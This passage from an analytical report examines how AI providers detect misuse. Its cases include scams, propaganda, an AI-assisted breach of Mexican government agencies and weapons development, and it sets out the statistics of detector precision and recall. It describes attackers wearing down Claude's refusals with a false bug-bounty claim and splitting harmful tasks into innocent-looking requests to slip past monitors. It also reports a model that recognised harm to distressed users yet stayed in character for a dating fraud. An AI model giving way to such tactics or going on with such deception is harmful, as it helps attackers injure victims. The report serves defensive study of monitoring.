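In the first, which OpenAI calls "Date Bait", a group very likely in Cambodia ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. Social media adverts led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Workers using ChatGPT then took over on the messaging app Telegram and talked the men into increasingly large payments. OpenAI estimates that the scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. It banned the accounts and a business customer, but does not say how it found the operation or how long the scam had been running.

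By then the scammers had departments for finding targets, receiving them and supervising staff, and they used OpenAI's models to produce daily reports on how much they might eventually take from each victim. A few users told ChatGPT that they were scam workers, and some gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. These admissions make the intent unusually clear. The scammers' messages suggest that they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

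In the second case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The account was therefore still open about two weeks after the refusal. OpenAI later banned it.

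The user's other reports described a much larger programme against critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake social media accounts and Chinese open-weight models run on its own computers. OpenAI searched the internet and found posts that matched the descriptions, including a hashtag from the campaign against Takaichi. Few people had seen them, and no video on one YouTube channel had more than four views. According to the user's own report, social media companies had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

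The dating scammers used OpenAI's models for much of their daily work, so the ban at least took away a tool they relied on. The Chinese operators had other models and staff, so banning one account probably did little to hinder them. But the investigation gave OpenAI evidence it could publish about a programme that operated mostly outside its service.

### Propaganda that found few readers

Influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion, usually give an AI company more time to catch them than hacks do. The operators first have to invent journalists, build websites and attract followers, and they may use an AI model for much of this work. A social media company usually sees the material only after it begins to circulate.

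Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine such operations. Anthropic rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category 6. It rated eight of the nine, and placed seven in Category 3 or lower. The eighth, which was rated higher, was a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who supplied propaganda for daily broadcast on a local radio station. Anthropic also removed an account in Kenya that had produced political posts in batches of 50, some about the 2027 election, but it found no sign that the posts had influenced real people.

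An operation can reach few people even if Anthropic is slow to stop it. A French advertising agency, for example, ran about 70 fake news websites and published at least 8,913 articles. Most of its fake X accounts dated from June and July 2025. On 11 September, several of the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, which Anthropic cites as a sign of coordination. The report covers only operations that Anthropic stopped from December 2025 onwards, so if the company noticed these articles when they appeared, it took at least eleven weeks to shut the operation down. The delay seems to have done little harm, because the articles attracted few genuine readers.

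Timing mattered more in Moldova, where a former editor at a Russian state media outlet used Claude to write articles and spread invented claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. By the report's dates, Anthropic stopped this activity at least two months after the vote. Anthropic did not rate the case's reach, and one post that matched Claude's output had only about 2,000 views.

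OpenAI's latest reports also cover influence operations. In June 2026, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, one of which blamed data centres for higher household electricity bills. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported on Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

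The most serious case followed in October, when OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one built around invented journalists. The Russian operators controlled a fake research centre. It hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Much of what the centre published was these employees' own research, so a detector of AI-written propaganda would not have caught it.

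OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5, the highest rating it has given to any operation it has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Iranian operators had placed almost 100 articles under false names. Both campaigns were therefore well past preparation when OpenAI banned the accounts.

### Google's evidence from victims

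Google can see how attackers use its Gemini models, and it can also see evidence from victims because it owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins. Google's Threat Intelligence Group combines evidence from both sources with its own tracking of hackers. Organisations call Mandiant in after a break-in, so its evidence almost always comes late, but it can include attacks that used another company's AI model.

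The group's descriptions of how attackers use AI changed quickly during 2026. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using AI to work more productively on tasks such as scouting targets and developing malware. By September, the group had found a criminal who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours, CyberInsider reported. The November edition described a growing move from simple prompting to systems of several autonomous agents.

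Google also has the best example of early detection. In May 2026, it reported finding a zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI, the first it had identified. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery "may have prevented that from happening". The wording is cautious because nobody can observe an attack that did not happen. Google credits "proactive counter discovery", which may have depended more on researchers looking for new attacks than on a detector on an AI model.

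### Before, during or after the harm

The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI caught in their main cases, and how late. In one case, "No Bell", an account that probably belonged to a Russian operator was used to write articles for African news sites. The articles criticised Western countries, and many appeared under the name of an academic who does not appear to exist.

| Case | First sign | Known duration | Harm by then | What followed |
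|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, espionage | Anthropic's own detection | Ten days of investigation after detection | A handful of break-ins | Bans; warnings to affected organisations; work with authorities |
| GTG-2002, extortion | Not stated | At least about a month | At least 17 organisations potentially affected | Bans; work on a new classifier; sharing of technical evidence |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Not stated | Not stated | Mail from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records | Disruption; stronger safeguards; intelligence sharing where appropriate |
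| GTG-50014, data theft | Not stated | Not stated, but attackers used one stolen AI credential for about three weeks | Over a terabyte from one victim; data from many other companies | Bans; contact with authorities and victims |
| GTG-10007, exploit development | Not stated | Not stated, but one workflow ran for at least a month | Theft of student and citizen records; new exploits | Bans; extra monitoring |
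| French agency's fake news sites | Investigations into influence operations in the region | From mid-2025 to December or later | At least 8,913 articles, with few real readers | Bans; new detection methods |
| Central African radio propaganda | Tip from a research group | Not stated | Daily broadcasts | Ban; new automated detectors |
| "Date Bait", dating scam | Not stated | Not stated | Probably hundreds of victims a month | Bans |
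| Chinese campaign against Takaichi | Not stated | About two weeks from refusal to progress report | Fake posts with very few views | Ban; public exposure |
| "No Bell", propaganda in Africa | Lead from Meta | Not stated | Articles on mainstream African news sites | Ban; Meta also removed the Facebook pages |

All five hacking operations had victims before the provider stopped them. Detection prevented further harm to the extent that the attackers depended on the model, but it came too late for the organisations whose data they had already taken. The companies may publish late catches more often than early ones because an attack with victims is more notable than an account closed on its first day.

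The reports include some early catches. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The system was at the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real people. OpenAI banned a small group of accounts, probably Chinese, that had drafted emails inviting US officials and analysts to paid consultations, in what looked like an attempt to recruit them. OpenAI could not determine whether the operators had sent any of the emails, so it may have acted before they did.

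The difference depends largely on how quickly each kind of misuse causes harm. Stealing a database can take an afternoon, while a fake newspaper may need months to win readers and a recruiter has to build trust. A provider that needs several weeks to investigate can therefore catch a fake newspaper or a recruiter early but a database thief far too late. The dating scam falls in between, since each victim took time to defraud but the group was targeting many at once.

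### Flags, investigators and tips

The reports only partly show how much of this detection is automatic. The clearest count is for the nine influence operations. Anthropic says it found two through "internal detections", five through its own investigations and two through tips. "Internal detections" presumably refers to automated detectors, but an investigation can also begin with an automated flag, so software may also have helped find some of the five attributed to investigations.

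Automated systems have also caught malicious use without a long investigation. Anthropic's August 2025 report includes the "auto-disruption" of a North Korean campaign to distribute malware. Such successes may be common but rarely reported, because there is little to write about when software closes an account at once.

Tips came from organisations that could see something the provider could not. The research group All Eyes on Wagner, which tracks Russia's Wagner mercenary company, alerted Anthropic to the Central African operation and confirmed the identities of the people involved. Meta gave OpenAI its lead in "No Bell". In the Kenyan case, OpenAI told Anthropic about an offender who had returned to OpenAI's service, and Anthropic then found related activity on Claude. Public reporting also led Anthropic in 2025 to many accounts belonging to North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep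 remote technology jobs under false pretences. Private exchanges with other companies then helped it find more.

Once investigators begin to read, what offenders wrote often helps the investigation. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Iranian propagandists hid their location with foreign phone numbers and software that disguised their internet connections, but then named their institutions and roles in conversation. A man in Bangladesh who produced fake news wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI mostly saw operators in the Russian campaign in Latin America writing reports for a superior, and in most cases did not see them create campaign material.

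Such documents can establish intent, but investigators can read them only if offenders do their administrative work on a monitored service. The Chinese user who reported on the campaign against Takaichi described a programme that already had its own local models. If the user had polished the progress reports on one of those models, OpenAI would have had only a single refused request as evidence.

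## How often are the detectors wrong?

A single refused request is weak evidence that a user is malicious, because harmless users also trigger refusals and flags. The strength of this evidence depends on the detector's quality and on the base rate of malicious use. When a service has hundreds of millions of users, the base rate usually matters more.

### Small error rates, very large numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, connects precision with recall, the false positive rate and the base rate:

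precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The first bracket gives the share of all users who are malicious and flagged, and the second adds the share who are innocent and flagged.

A hypothetical provider has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 1 in 100,000 is malicious. Each week, its detector flags 90% of the malicious users (its recall) and 0.1% of the innocent ones (its false positive rate). That is 10,800 of the 12,000 malicious users and about 1.2 million innocent ones. About 0.9% of the flagged users are therefore malicious (the detector's precision), or one for roughly every 111 innocent people.

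Even if the detector caught all 12,000 malicious users, precision would rise only to about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to about 8%, which helps explain why Google DeepMind's researchers penalised false alarms on ordinary requests so heavily. Precision depends just as much on the base rate, which is the number providers know least about. If 1 user in 1,000 were malicious, the original detector would have a precision of 47%.

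A low error rate per request can also affect many users. Suppose the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent requests and a typical user sent 50 requests a week. If the errors were random, about 5% of innocent users, or nearly 60 million people, would get at least one false flag every week. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% of traffic refused is a share of requests, so it does not translate directly into a share of users.

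No provider could act on 1.2 million flags a week by hand. At five minutes each, they would occupy about 2,500 full-time reviewers. The usual answer is a second check. Suppose the hypothetical provider adds one that keeps 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones:

| Stage | Malicious users | Innocent users | Share who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 12,000 | about 1.2 billion | 0.001% |
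| Flagged by the detector | 10,800 | about 1.2 million | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 9,720 | about 12,000 | 45% |

Precision rises fiftyfold. The price is some recall, since the two stages together now miss 2,280 malicious users instead of 1,200.

This calculation assumes that the second check clears falsely flagged users as often as it would clear innocent users chosen at random. But these users were flagged because their behaviour looked malicious to a detector, and a security tester who asks for working attack code may look just as suspicious to another model, or to a person who sees only the text. If a tenth of the false flags are of this kind and the second check keeps them all, about 131,000 innocent users would remain flagged, and precision would be 7% instead of 45%. If both stages made the same mistakes, the second check would not clear any of the innocent users.

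A second check therefore helps most when it uses different evidence from the first, such as an account's history or proof that the user has permission to test a system. Even 45% precision may be too low for some purposes. A provider might accept it when choosing which accounts to investigate, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts automatically, and a worse one for reporting people to the police.

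### Predicting violence and screening air passengers

The same arithmetic applies when courts try to identify dangerous people in advance. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) examines the scoring tools that US courts use to assess more than a million defendants before trial each year. In most jurisdictions, only 2% to 5% of released defendants are rearrested for a violent felony while awaiting trial.

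The analysis depends on the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate. It measures how many times more likely a tool is to flag someone who will be a true case than someone who will not. Bayes' rule then sets a minimum for any desired precision:

likelihood ratio ≥ (precision ÷ (1 − precision)) × ((1 − base rate) ÷ base rate)

For a flag to be right half the time, the likelihood ratio a tool needs depends only on the base rate. It needs a ratio of about 32 at a base rate of 3%, and 99 at 1%. Published evidence suggests that current tools reach about 2 to 6. Even with a ratio of 6 and a base rate of 3%, only about 16% of the people labelled high-risk for violence would be rearrested for a violent offence.

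Pollanen also proves that recalibration cannot close this gap. Recalibrating means rescaling a tool's scores so that, for example, the predicted event happens in 10% of the cases given a 10% risk. This makes the stated risks more accurate but leaves the defendants in the same order, so every threshold, once rescaled, still separates the same people. Only better information can improve the tool's ability to tell them apart. The limit applies to any method of classification, including human judgement.

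AI providers have stronger evidence than courts do because they can often see the harmful act itself, such as an order to destroy a company's records, while a court must predict a future crime from a person's past. At its stricter setting, Reflection AI's probe detected about 80% of harmful sessions under a 1% limit on false alarms, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 80. With that ratio, precision would reach 50% only if at least one session in about 81 were harmful. The hypothetical detector above has a ratio of 900 and would need almost 100,000 to reach 50% precision. Its second check multiplies the ratio by 90, to 81,000, so precision is just under half. The ratios multiply only if the two stages make unrelated mistakes.

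False flags can also fall more heavily on some groups than others. Many court tools add up records such as earlier arrests, and people in heavily policed neighbourhoods collect more of these records even if they would never commit a violent crime. In Pollanen's simplified model, this lowers the best precision that a tool can achieve for the over-policed group, even when both groups offend equally often. The model assumes that future offenders in both groups have similar records, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size. AI monitoring could have a similar effect on security researchers and virologists, whose ordinary work produces many of the signs that detectors look for.

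Air passengers in Europe are screened on a scale closer to that of a large AI service. Under an EU directive, airlines pass booking data to national authorities, whose software compares it with police databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or other serious crime. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 500,000 false positives a year within the EU. The estimate is based on an assumed accuracy of 99.9%, which outsiders cannot check because the real accuracy is secret by law.

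The EU's highest court requires a person to check every automated match before the authorities act on it, similar to the second check in the hypothetical example. Wernick and colleagues argue that the court relied on this human check without considering how many false matches a very low base rate produces. Some innocent people may remain on the list even after the check. The court also didn't define what counts as a true match, which makes any claim about accuracy hard to test.

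The researchers surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and found that people would accept a false positive rate of 14.7% for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel. A rate of 14.7% would mean about 29 false flags on a plane with 200 innocent passengers. Wernick and colleagues suggest that Finns' strong trust in their authorities may explain some of this tolerance, but they question how well people consider harm to the privacy of others. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that users of an AI service would accept similar rates, especially those who lost their accounts.

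AI providers also have to decide what counts as a true case. Anthropic banned accounts linked to scientists whose research on viruses or toxins could serve either medicine or weapons, but it does not claim that these scientists intended harm. Several of the users had hidden their location to get around the company's ban on use in certain countries. Those bans were correct if a true case means any breach of the provider's rules. If it means intent to harm, nobody has established whether they were false alarms.

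### Why recall in the field is unknown

A false alarm leaves a record that someone can check, and sometimes angers a customer. But a provider cannot simply count the malicious users it misses, because their logs look like everyone else's. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. Even if those were all the hostile hackers Anthropic had caught, it would have caught 83% of them if there were 1,000 on the service, and 8% if there were 10,000.

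The cases that become public are also unlikely to resemble those that do not, a problem known as selection bias. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found that every operation it documented had come to light through the attackers' own security mistakes or through monitoring by an AI provider, and none through the victims' defences. Attackers who avoid such mistakes, and who use stolen credentials or run their own models, "remain unclassified".

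The public record therefore overrepresents careless attackers and those whose activity a provider could monitor. This also makes detectors look better than they are. If a provider tests a new detector on cases from its files, those cases include only malicious users whom some earlier method could find, so the test may be a poor measure of how well the detector finds the others.

One of the operations in the digest, a platform called Bissa Scanner, had been running since September 2025 and had broken into more than 900 systems. Its operator used Claude Code to understand and repair the platform's code and to pick out the most valuable access. Much of this work would look like routine software maintenance. Researchers exposed the platform in April 2026 after finding a server the operator had left open. Check Point Research says the operator reached Claude through Anthropic's standard API, so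 Anthropic could in principle have monitored the traffic.

### The breach of the Mexican government

The best-documented case that the detectors may have missed is a campaign against nine Mexican government bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The attacker used Claude Code for much of the hacking and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the results. Gambit Security, an Israeli security start-up, made the campaign public. Live Science reports that the firm first posted about it on 24 February and published its technical report on 10 April.

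Gambit's researchers were testing new ways to observe hackers online when they found material the attacker had left publicly accessible, including long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. According to Claims Journal, the victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility.

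Claude resisted at first. The attacker claimed to be working on a bug bounty, in which an organisation pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems, but also wanted to delete logs. Claude objected, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". The attacker persisted and overcame Claude's resistance after about 40 minutes, Live Science reports. Claude still questioned or refused some requests later in the campaign, and at times asked for evidence that the user was authorised.

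The attacker then compromised six government entities between 27 December and 4 January, according to leaked conversations examined in Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking*. Over the whole campaign, Claude ran 5,317 commands on victims' systems in 34 sessions, in response to 1,088 recorded prompts, according to Gambit's report as cited in VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. About three quarters of the attacker's remote commands came from Claude Code. A separate program sent data from 305 internal servers to OpenAI's model, which produced 2,597 reports that the attacker used to direct further work.

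Gambit says the stolen material included tax records for 195 million identities, 15.5 million vehicle records and 3.6 million records of property owners. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the tax figure cannot be a count of living residents.

The attacker broke into the Monterrey utility's office network in January. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, describes how Claude then found a server that connected this network to industrial equipment, identified it as important without being told to look for such systems, and tried large numbers of passwords on it. The attempts failed, and Dragos examined more than 350 files from this part of the campaign and found no evidence that the attacker had reached the equipment that controls the water supply.

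Some details are disputed. Gambit's April report describes one operator, while Live Science refers to a small group. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and Jalisco's state government denied that anyone had breached its systems. Gambit also had a commercial reason to seek attention, since it announced $61 million in funding at the same time as its first findings. But Trend Micro was already tracking the same attacker and had found conversations with the AI agent on an exposed server. Its researchers confirmed the match using technical details that Gambit published. There is therefore good evidence that the campaign took place, although the figure for the amount of data stolen comes mainly from Gambit.

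It is much less clear what the AI companies had noticed. An Anthropic representative told Claims Journal that the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This suggests that Gambit's information prompted the investigation, but Anthropic may already have flagged the activity. OpenAI said that it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. It also thanked Gambit for contacting it. Neither company said when it first noticed the attacker.

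OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with Gambit's. Gambit says that ChatGPT advised the attacker on how to move through networks and how likely the operation was to be noticed, which OpenAI's statement appears to deny. Gambit also says that OpenAI's models analysed the stolen files. They could have done this and still refused to help with the break-ins, since summarising server data can look like ordinary office work.

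The dates suggest that Anthropic probably did not catch the attacker early enough to prevent the theft. Dragos says that Gambit recovered the material in late February, after the campaign had ended. If Anthropic learned of the attacker only from Gambit, its bans came after the theft. If one of its own detectors flagged the attacker earlier, Anthropic did not act in time to keep the campaign from spreading to nine government bodies. Either way, useful evidence was available from the start. Claude had objected to what the user wanted, and repeated attempts to get past a refusal are among the signs of misuse that Zhang and colleagues recommend monitoring. Anthropic's representative said that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, includes probes that can disrupt misuse, but did not say whether they would have stopped this attacker.

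### Looking for what the detectors missed

Providers can search their own records for activity their detectors may have missed. Anthropic recently reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Its threat report describes only five biological cases in detail, so the published cases give a poor idea of how much potentially sensitive research passes through the service.

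Most of the projects in the sweep were ordinary science, so it doesn't show that Anthropic had missed 35 malicious users. The figure is better evidence of how hard it is to judge intent, even in a group that the company chose for its links to hostile states. To estimate recall from such a search, Anthropic would have to decide which projects were malicious and count how many of those had already triggered a flag.

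A more controlled method is to plant test accounts. Testers pose as malicious users on the live service without warning the staff who review flags, then count how many of their accounts the provider catches. If it caught 30 out of 50, the estimated recall would be 60%, with a margin of error from roughly 46% to 72%. Unlike a laboratory test of a detector, this tests the whole process from flag to decision. However, it measures recall only for the kinds of misuse that testers think of. Reflection AI's probe did much better on simulated attacks than on harmful sessions from deployment, so planted accounts could easily overstate recall.

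An outside auditor could instead examine real accounts that the detectors did not flag, but misses are rare. In the hypothetical service with 1.2 billion users, the detector missed 1,200 malicious ones, or about one in a million. An auditor who checked 10,000 unflagged users at random would almost certainly find none. The auditor could then conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 3 in 10,000 unflagged users are malicious (a common statistical rule divides three by the sample size), which would allow for as many as 360,000 missed users. The auditor would do better to check mostly accounts that scored just below the threshold, and to take smaller samples from the rest. Even then, a malicious user whose requests all scored very low would probably escape.

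Investigators could estimate recall without relying on the detectors by starting with a collection of break-ins or frauds, identifying the AI accounts behind them, and asking the provider how many it had already flagged. The Mexican breach is one such case, but an estimate needs many, and they are hard to collect. Trend Micro found signs that an AI agent had helped in a second campaign, against financial organisations in Brazil, but could not determine which model the attackers had used, and therefore which provider to ask. Starting with victims also leaves out malicious users who have not yet harmed anyone, the users a provider would most like to catch.

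The last method compares two lists of offenders from different sources, such as a provider's bans and a security firm's investigations. Ecologists use the same technique to estimate how many fish live in a lake: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The formula is

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both lists

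Suppose a provider lists 40 cases of malicious use, a security firm lists 20, and 10 are on both lists. The provider found half of the firm's cases, which suggests that it finds about half of all cases. The total would then be about 80. The two lists contain 50 different cases, so about 30 would be on neither.

With numbers this small, a few cases can change the estimate substantially. An overlap of 5 would give an estimate of 160, and an overlap of 15 would give 53. Investigators may fail to recognise that entries on the two lists refer to the same offender, because companies give the same attacker different names and one person can have many accounts. A Bangladeshi producer of fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, according to Anthropic. Missed matches make the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

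The assumption most likely to fail is that the lists are independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more likely than any other case to appear on the other. Companies exchange tips, which puts the same offenders on several lists. Careless offenders are also more likely to appear on several lists, even when companies share nothing. Gambit and Trend Micro, for example, both learned about the Mexican attacker from material that the attacker had left exposed. This kind of dependence increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. In the example, if both lists could include only careless offenders, the estimate would be 80 however many careful offenders had escaped notice.

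## Can monitors recognise harm when each request looks harmless?

A careful malicious user may never send a request that should be flagged, because the harm may come from what the user plans to do with an answer, or from combining several answers. Improving the classifier doesn't help if the text lacks the information required to recognise the harm.

Requests that serve a harmful purpose can look harmless in three main ways. A user can split a harmful task into parts that look harmless individually. In dual-use work, a monitor may see the whole project and still be unable to tell whether it will lead to a medicine or a weapon. In some frauds, the conversation is unremarkable and the deception takes place elsewhere, such as in an app's advertising. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes cases of all three. Watching an account over time helps a good deal with split tasks, less with dual-use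 work, and very little when the deception happens outside the conversation.

### Weapons software, one session at a time

According to SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026), a group Anthropic calls GTG-87001 worked in northern Yemen, which Iran-backed Houthi rebels control. It had three projects: a guided rocket with a flight computer of the kind found in phones, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. The group used Claude Code in place of software engineers to develop the programs that steer a vehicle and keep it stable. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code.

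Much of the group's work, such as adapting an open-source autopilot, tuning its settings and running flight simulations, is work that a drone hobbyist or an engineering student might do. Its members hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed their purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. When a test firing of a guided rocket apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to ask why.

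Anthropic found the group through its own investigations into suspected weapons development and banned the accounts. It has no evidence that the group deployed a working weapon. But before the ban, the members had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, so they could continue part of the work unobserved.

In another case, an Iranian user, GTG-30006, built spyware and fake login pages to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests. Anthropic says its safeguards were less effective when the user split the work into ordinary web-development tasks and continued in later, smaller sessions. It gives no refusal rate for those sessions, so the size of the difference is unknown.

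People planning something complicated tend to ask about it bit by bit, whether or not they are trying to avoid a monitor. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the January 2025 attack with a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel, which left one person dead and seven injured. The attacker had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, a question any tourist might ask.

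### Dull purchases and serious science

GTG-27006, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, used Claude to look for German-made magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), several thousand solar wafers of the grade used in spacecraft, and oxygen systems for aircrew. All of these have civilian uses, and the manager claimed the magnetometers were for biomedical work. Claude helped find middlemen in mainland China and Hong Kong, draft requests for quotes and write tender documents. Such requests are, in Anthropic's words, "individually mundane", which makes this kind of procurement especially hard to detect.

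The manager also had Claude write briefings for a director, which openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A reviewer who had read one of these would have understood the price enquiries differently. Anthropic does not say whether the briefings exposed the operation, but they show why it helps to read an account's conversations together. Reviewers would not have had the briefings to read if the manager had been more discreet and written them without AI.

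The biology cases are harder because there may be no incriminating document to find. In the first of Anthropic's five cases, a classifier blocked the request that led to the investigation. The other four show how much the outcome depends on the kind of work:

| Biology case | Work | Possible benefit | Possible harm | What the classifier did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | How bird flu adapts to mammals | Early recognition of dangerous natural strains | Deliberate creation of such a strain, or a laboratory accident | Kept the work off the stronger models |
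| 3 | Grant application on how relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | Weakened viruses | Viruses that keep or gain this ability | Let it through |
| 4 | Atlas of venom toxins, with software to design new ones | Painkillers and antidepressants | Paralysing agents | Mostly let it through |
| 5 | Redesign of toxins by computer | New treatments | New toxic agents | Mostly let it through |

In the bird flu case, the classifier limited the help without stopping the research. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with the older, weaker models Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models mainly gave clerical help with planning and data analysis. In the smallpox case, the far more capable Opus 5 drafted the whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experiments and the statistics. The application's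 stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the classifier did not block it.

The classifier let the two toxin projects through because Anthropic designed it to keep novices away from known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were scientists working on new compounds. In one project, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. This could be concealment or ordinary caution about unpublished work.

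Anthropic concludes that in highly technical dual-use fields, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because it cannot reliably identify the user's intent. The company now thinks the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Five hand-picked cases can't prove this, but the reasoning is sound, because if the same answer helps both legitimate and malicious users, a classifier must either allow it for both or block it for both, wherever the threshold is set.

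Refusing requests that look harmless can also block legitimate use. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released with stricter biology safeguards, refused some exam questions on anatomy and physiology that medical students face every year. The study could not establish whether the biology classifier was responsible.

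Asking users about their purpose would not reliably reveal harmful use, even if they all told the truth. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in such a programme could honestly state a harmless purpose while helping to build a weapon.

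Human reviewers also struggle when they have only the text. In *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts sorted requests into benign, ambiguous and high-risk. They had to discuss the borderline ones because details about permission were often missing. Of the 150 requests they agreed on, a third were classed as ambiguous. In the user study in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), 35% of participants' answers about a request connected with a cyberattack leaned towards refusal and 42% were neutral or unsure. For a request connected with bomb-making, 66% leaned towards refusal. If people disagree this much about a request, a detector trained on their judgements cannot agree with all of them.

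### Thousands of invented people

GTG-15001 was an app studio in China that built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who talked with at least 25,000 users and produced about 2.36 million messages. Roughly three quarters of the profiles users saw were AI characters. The rest belonged to real people the studio paid to do what Claude could not, such as appear on live video calls. Sending messages used up a quota, which users refilled with coins they bought in the app.

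The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion or role-play app. Conversations in a legitimate app may read exactly the same, but the customer knows that the character is artificial. The studio's operation was a fraud because of what the users believed and how the studio made its money, and Anthropic says that neither was visible within any exchange.

In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in character. In some of these, the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. A monitor that reads the reasoning as well as the answers might have caught these cases, though a handful among millions of messages would be easy to miss.

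A longer account history would mostly have shown more flirting, because the decisive evidence was in the apps' advertising, the payment system and the experience of the people who paid. The studio also used other companies' models to suggest replies for its paid workers and to create profile pictures, so no single AI provider saw the whole operation. Anthropic does not say how it discovered the fraud, but it says that most of the accounts were connected to Chinese reseller networks and that it often shuts down such accounts through more general checks for account abuse. The way the studio obtained access to the models may therefore have been easier to detect than the way it used them.

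### Counting what one user has collected

The obvious defence against split tasks is to consider a user's requests together. The benchmark by Brown and colleagues, first released in June 2025 and later revised, tests both the attack and this defence. Its main part is 50 biology questions that the best-protected models usually refuse and that weaker models cannot answer. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly. When a weak model broke each question into innocent-looking parts, put those to GPT-5 and combined the replies, it answered 45% to 51% correctly. The best jailbreak, a prompt designed to overcome a model's refusals, reached only 19%. Jailbreaks did at least as well as splitting against models that refused less, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so splitting is most useful against the models with the strongest refusals.

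The split requests were also harder to detect. The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. Llama Guard, a small text classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split requests. After extra training on examples of each, its scores rose to 0.89 and 0.76.

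Brown and colleagues then gave the detector a memory that kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, which a language model judged together. With the larger Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the small trained classifier, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so a memory helps little when the model is poor at connecting related requests. Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the most recent ones, which harmless questions soon push out. Even so, mixing enough harmless requests in with the harmful ones led to many more false positives.

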